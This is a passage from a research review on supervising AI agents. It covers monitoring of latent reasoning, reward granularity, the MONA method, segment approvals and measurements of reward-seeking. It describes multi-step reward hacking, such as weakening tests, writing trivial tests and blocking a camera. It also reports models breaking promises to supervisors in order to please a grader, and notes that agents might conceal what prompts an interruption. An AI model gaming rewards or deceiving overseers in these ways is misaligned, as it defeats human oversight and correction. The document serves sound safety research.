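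The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations as it wrote the answer. It worked about as reliably for latent reasoning as for written reasoning. Monitors that read written reasoning could match it on maths, where a borrowed answer often didn't follow from the working. On commonsense questions, many lines of reasoning can support the same answer, so the text was less useful for monitoring. For latent reasoning, a monitor trained on text translations of the hidden vectors closed the gap on maths but not on commonsense questions.

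This shows that latent reasoning doesn't always hide behaviour that developers already know how to look for. The probe learned from labelled examples, which the researchers could produce by running each question with and without the hint. They had also trained the models further to rely on hints. Developers won't have such labels for misconduct they haven't thought of, but a person reading plain text can sometimes notice something unexpected. The monitors also became less accurate on unfamiliar commonsense questions.

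Learned controllers like those in internal RL might be easier to interpret than a long chain of hidden vectors, because one short code can cover a whole subgoal. An observer could run the model under many codes and build a dictionary of what each one makes it do. The base model stays frozen during reinforcement learning, so training changes which codes the policy chooses but not what each code does, and the dictionary should remain valid.

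So far this is only a hope for language models. Kobayashi and colleagues tried a latent version of the subgoal replacement proposed above, inserting codes partway through an episode, but the simulated ant still missed its target most of the time. An observer who knew the code therefore could not have reliably predicted what the ant would do. The policy could also choose codes unlike any in the dictionary. If the text translated from latent reasoning affects the reward, as it does in ATP-Latent, the model could learn to produce vectors that decode into tidy equations, whether or not it used those equations to reach its answer.

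## At which level should an overseer reward and approve?

Reading an agent's subgoals can help an overseer notice trouble, but the overseer also has to decide what to reward. If a coding agent takes 50 turns to build a program, the overseer could reward the finished program, each completed subgoal, or every turn. The choice affects how quickly the agent learns, how much the overseer has to judge at once, and where the agent can cheat.

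### What an agent can game at each level

| What earns the reward | What the overseer has to judge | How a coding agent could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The finished program | One result, without the work behind it | Weaken the tests on turn 10 so that a broken program passes on turn 50 |
| Each completed subgoal | Whether the agent met the subgoal | Choose easy subgoals, or meet them in a way that causes problems later |
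| Each turn | Whether the turn seems useful | Take turns that look productive and achieve little |

An outcome reward needs the fewest judgments, but it lets the agent reach the result in any way that scores well. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate between screens, with most of the reward depending on the final turn. The agents could click or declare the task complete. Early in training, one model's outputs became much shorter while its reward rose rapidly, which the researchers identified as reward hacking. They avoided it by reducing the variety of actions.

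More frequent rewards don't prevent reward hacking by themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a conversation experiment in which a reward model scored every reply and the language model trained on the average score. The language model's results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The language model had learned some of the same tricks seen in single-response training, such as stacking several questions in one reply.

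How often to reward an agent is also a separate choice from how far back each reward counts. Even with a reward on every turn, standard reinforcement learning trains each action on the rewards that follow it, so the coding agent can learn to accept a slightly lower reward on turn 10 for a much larger one on turn 50.

Supervising work in parts is an older idea. In 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants to help them evaluate the work of more capable agents. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages and then combining the summaries, so a person could judge one piece without reading the whole book. Other researchers used process supervision, rewarding individual steps in maths solutions. All of these make each judgment easier. But if training still passes later rewards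 back to earlier steps, the agent learns whatever process looks good and leads to a high final reward, which may still include cheating.

### How MONA works

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed giving a step no credit for the rewards that come after it. The method is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which it takes at least two steps to get the high reward, such as weakening a test and then submitting a program that passes it.

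Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left\{ \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j) \right\}$$

The sum contains all the later rewards, up to the last step $T$. MONA removes it and maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer thinks ahead, but the training does not. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer at the time.

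Farquhar and colleagues state the effect on incentives as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, the objective for action $a_i$ contains only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two rewards and the state that the action immediately affects.

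The theorem leaves two gaps. First, the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Second, the theorem describes only what training rewards, and a model may do other things too. An agent could take the first step of a hack because that step happens to score well on its own, or because it learned the habit elsewhere.

### The test-writing experiment

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash on short Python problems. In the first step, Gemini wrote ten tests from a problem description. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but, by design, not for how well they covered the problem. In the second step, Gemini wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. Gemini could cheat by writing correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output.

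The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for quality, and the model's programs pass 50% of the thorough tests and 95% of the trivial ones. Ignoring discounting and small penalties, the rewards would be:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
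|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training strongly favours the trivial tests. In this example, MONA gives the model no reason to prefer trivial tests over thorough ones, or the reverse.

The experiment's results fit this reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with identical rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the model never saw. Models under both methods tried the hack during training, so MONA's advantage on those tests wasn't just that its models never came across it.

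The set-up was artificial. Each episode had only two steps, and the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The model could also still hack a single step by writing a program that listed the expected answers to its tests. In a second experiment, on simulated loan applications, MONA also prevented a hack that appeared under ordinary training.

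### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging a step by whether it seems like a good idea, without finding out what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested the alternative in the loan task by having a frozen model finish each attempt and using the result as approval for the first step. The hack returned, because the agent learned to word its first step so that the frozen model would complete it.

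This rules out some of the best credit assignment methods as sources of approval. Estimating a step's value from sampled continuations, as VinePPO does, works well when success means a correct answer, but when the reward has a flaw, it gives a high value to any step that makes the flaw easier to exploit.

Approval is safest when the overseer asks how they would finish the task themselves and whether the agent's step would help. This is also the most restrictive approach, since the agent can't learn a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect overseers should often instead predict how useful a step will be to the agent, because people can usually evaluate a plan more easily than produce one. An overseer could also delegate the prediction to experts or a prediction market. But traders who noticed a hack might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning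 the hack, and the overseer would then approve it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, used a grid world from the original paper in which an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original researchers' released data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used this hack 91.5% of the time, while those trained using MONA with exact approval never did and completed the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with simple learned classifiers. Agents trained with the best version also never hacked, but they completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

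Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

MONA probably loses some performance even when the approval is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it. But they also prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would get from the resulting state, MONA does at least as well as that expert. With ideal approval, it finds the best policy. The loss therefore depends on how far ahead the overseer can predict an action's consequences.

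In 2025, MONA's developers considered it probably unnecessary for systems at the time and recommended better monitoring first. Multi-step hacking has since appeared outside purpose-built experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

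### Approving segments instead of turns

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step in MONA the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately and in which the agent can't do unacceptable harm. A step doesn't have to be a single turn, and a segment governed by one subgoal is a natural candidate.

Suppose the coding agent's 50 turns are divided into segments of four, with two turns left over for the last segment. The overseer then gives 13 approvals instead of 50. If they have 100 minutes, that leaves nearly eight minutes for each segment, compared with two for each turn. But if they judge only what each segment achieved, nobody checks how the agent achieved it. If training also passes rewards back within a segment, the agent can learn any hack that fits into four turns. The location of the boundaries therefore matters as much as their number. When the agent writes both the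 tests and the program in one segment, the whole test-writing hack fits inside it. If a boundary separates the two tasks, MONA can prevent the program's reward from reinforcing the agent's earlier choice of tests.

MONA conflicts with a main purpose of hierarchical credit assignment, which is to carry a late reward back to early decisions through fewer steps. HiPER, for example, gives a subgoal credit for what later subgoals achieve, so an agent can learn that finding a cup early leads to reward later. A coding agent could learn in the same way that writing trivial tests leads to reward. MONA prevents agents from learning either behavior from later rewards, so the overseer has to teach the useful one, finding the cup.

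Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise that lets rewards count over a limited number of steps, $M$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\{ \sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^{I}(s_j,a_j) + r^{A}(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1}) \right\}$$

In the grid world, looking further ahead tended to improve the agent's performance but also made hacking more likely. When the approval was noisy, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well.

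A hierarchical agent could use a similar rule, with ordinary credit assignment inside each segment and the overseer's approval at the end of it. The approval would have to replace the critic's estimate of future reward, because the critic learns that estimate from later outcomes. HiPER uses this estimate even when it credits individual actions. An agent that decides when to change subgoals would also need a limit on segment length, or it could extend its horizon by keeping one subgoal. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a language agent.

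During training, another model can give many of the approvals, so 50 per attempt may be practical. People supervising a deployed agent have less patience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent see so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention. Thirteen careful approvals could be safer than 50 careless ones, although the overseer would then need a way to intervene between approvals.

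### Interrupting a segment

For the options framework, Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent does no worse when it interrupts an option early to switch to a better choice, and that it does strictly better from any state where it has some chance of reaching such an interruption.

They illustrated this with a navigation task in which each of the agent's seven options moved it straight to a landmark. The best route using complete options took 600 steps. When the agent could leave an option before reaching the landmark, it cut the corners and took 474 steps. The best possible route, using individual small movements, took 425. Interruption therefore removed 72% of the extra steps caused by planning with complete options, with little extra computation. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) later extended interruption to agents that maximise their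 average reward over time instead of a discounted total.

This suggests that an overseer could approve a whole segment and still stop it at any turn. The theorem doesn't directly cover that case, because it assumes that the options' values are correct and that the same reward defines both those values and the decision to interrupt. An overseer who stops an agent for safety reasons is applying a different standard, so the interruption may lower the task reward and still be right. If interruptions do lower the reward, ordinary training also gives the agent an incentive to hide whatever prompts them.

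Some people already supervise agents roughly this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study which found that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. The longest sessions ran for over 40 minutes without supervision. Interrupting works only if someone notices the problem in time, and it can't recall an email the agent has already sent, so irreversible actions still need approval in advance.

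### Different rewards for plans and actions

An overseer may also want different things from an agent's plan and from the way it carries the plan out. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, let a designer specify a reward for each:

$$r_H(o^-, s, o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_L(s, o, a)$$

The high-level reward $r_H$ scores the choice of subtask $o$ in state $s$ after the previous subtask $o^-$. The low-level reward $r_L$ scores an action $a$ during that subtask. In a simulated rescue, $r_H$ can favour delivering all supplies of one type before starting on another, and $r_L$ can penalise crossing dangerous areas while carrying supplies.

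The researchers had GPT-4o turn written instructions into reward functions, then trained simulated agents on those functions. The table shows the percentage of agents that followed the high-level instruction perfectly.

| Task | No reward for the instruction | One flat reward | Rewards at two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 20.0% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Moving food to a sink | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% |
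| Making a salad | 0.0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The last two columns include only agents that completed the task, out of at most 24 reward functions per method, so the exact percentages are uncertain. People who watched videos of the rescue and salad agents also rated the two-level versions better at following the instructions. In the rescue task, the two-level versions received an average overall rating of 4.64 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for the flat versions.

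Qian and colleagues prove that a flat reward $r(s,a)$ can't express some of these instructions, because the state doesn't record which subtask the agent is on or which one it did before. This limitation mostly disappears for a language agent whose state includes the full transcript with its subgoals. Two levels may still make the reward easier to write. In the salad task, a flat reward could have expressed the instruction, but GPT-4o wrote such a reward only once.

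For the coding agent, a two-level reward could allow changes to the test files during "write the tests" and penalise them during "fix the program". But an agent that writes its own subgoals could avoid the penalty by declaring that it was writing tests whenever it changed those files. The agents in these experiments chose from a fixed set of subtasks, which prevents that. However, their high-level training still passed later rewards back to earlier choices, so two-level rewards don't remove the incentive that MONA targets.

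### When the agent aims to please the grader

All of these arrangements rely on a grader or overseer whose judgment the agent might learn to target. In the o3 experiment mentioned earlier, Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by how much a model's beliefs about its grader change its behaviour.

To change those beliefs, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The researchers needed this contrast because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that its developers want the same thing.

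Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that would help them finish a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of o3 mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when its developers wanted the opposite. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preferences on neutral matters of style also influenced the model more as training went on, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others. The model's behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The versions of o3 had no safety training and came from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

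Outcome rewards can increase reward-seeking too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained models on coding problems, rewarding accepted solutions without supervising the process, and the models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues tested these models and found that, on one measure of style, the grader's influence had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

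MONA would remove a reward-seeking agent's training incentive to set up later rewards, but it would leave the incentive to win approval for the current step. If the overseer can't judge that step well, the agent may learn only to make it look useful. Højmark and colleagues did not compare outcome rewards with step-by-step approval, so their results don't show which produces less reward-seeking. Their method could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with each kind of reward, and measuring how strongly each responds to new beliefs about its grader.
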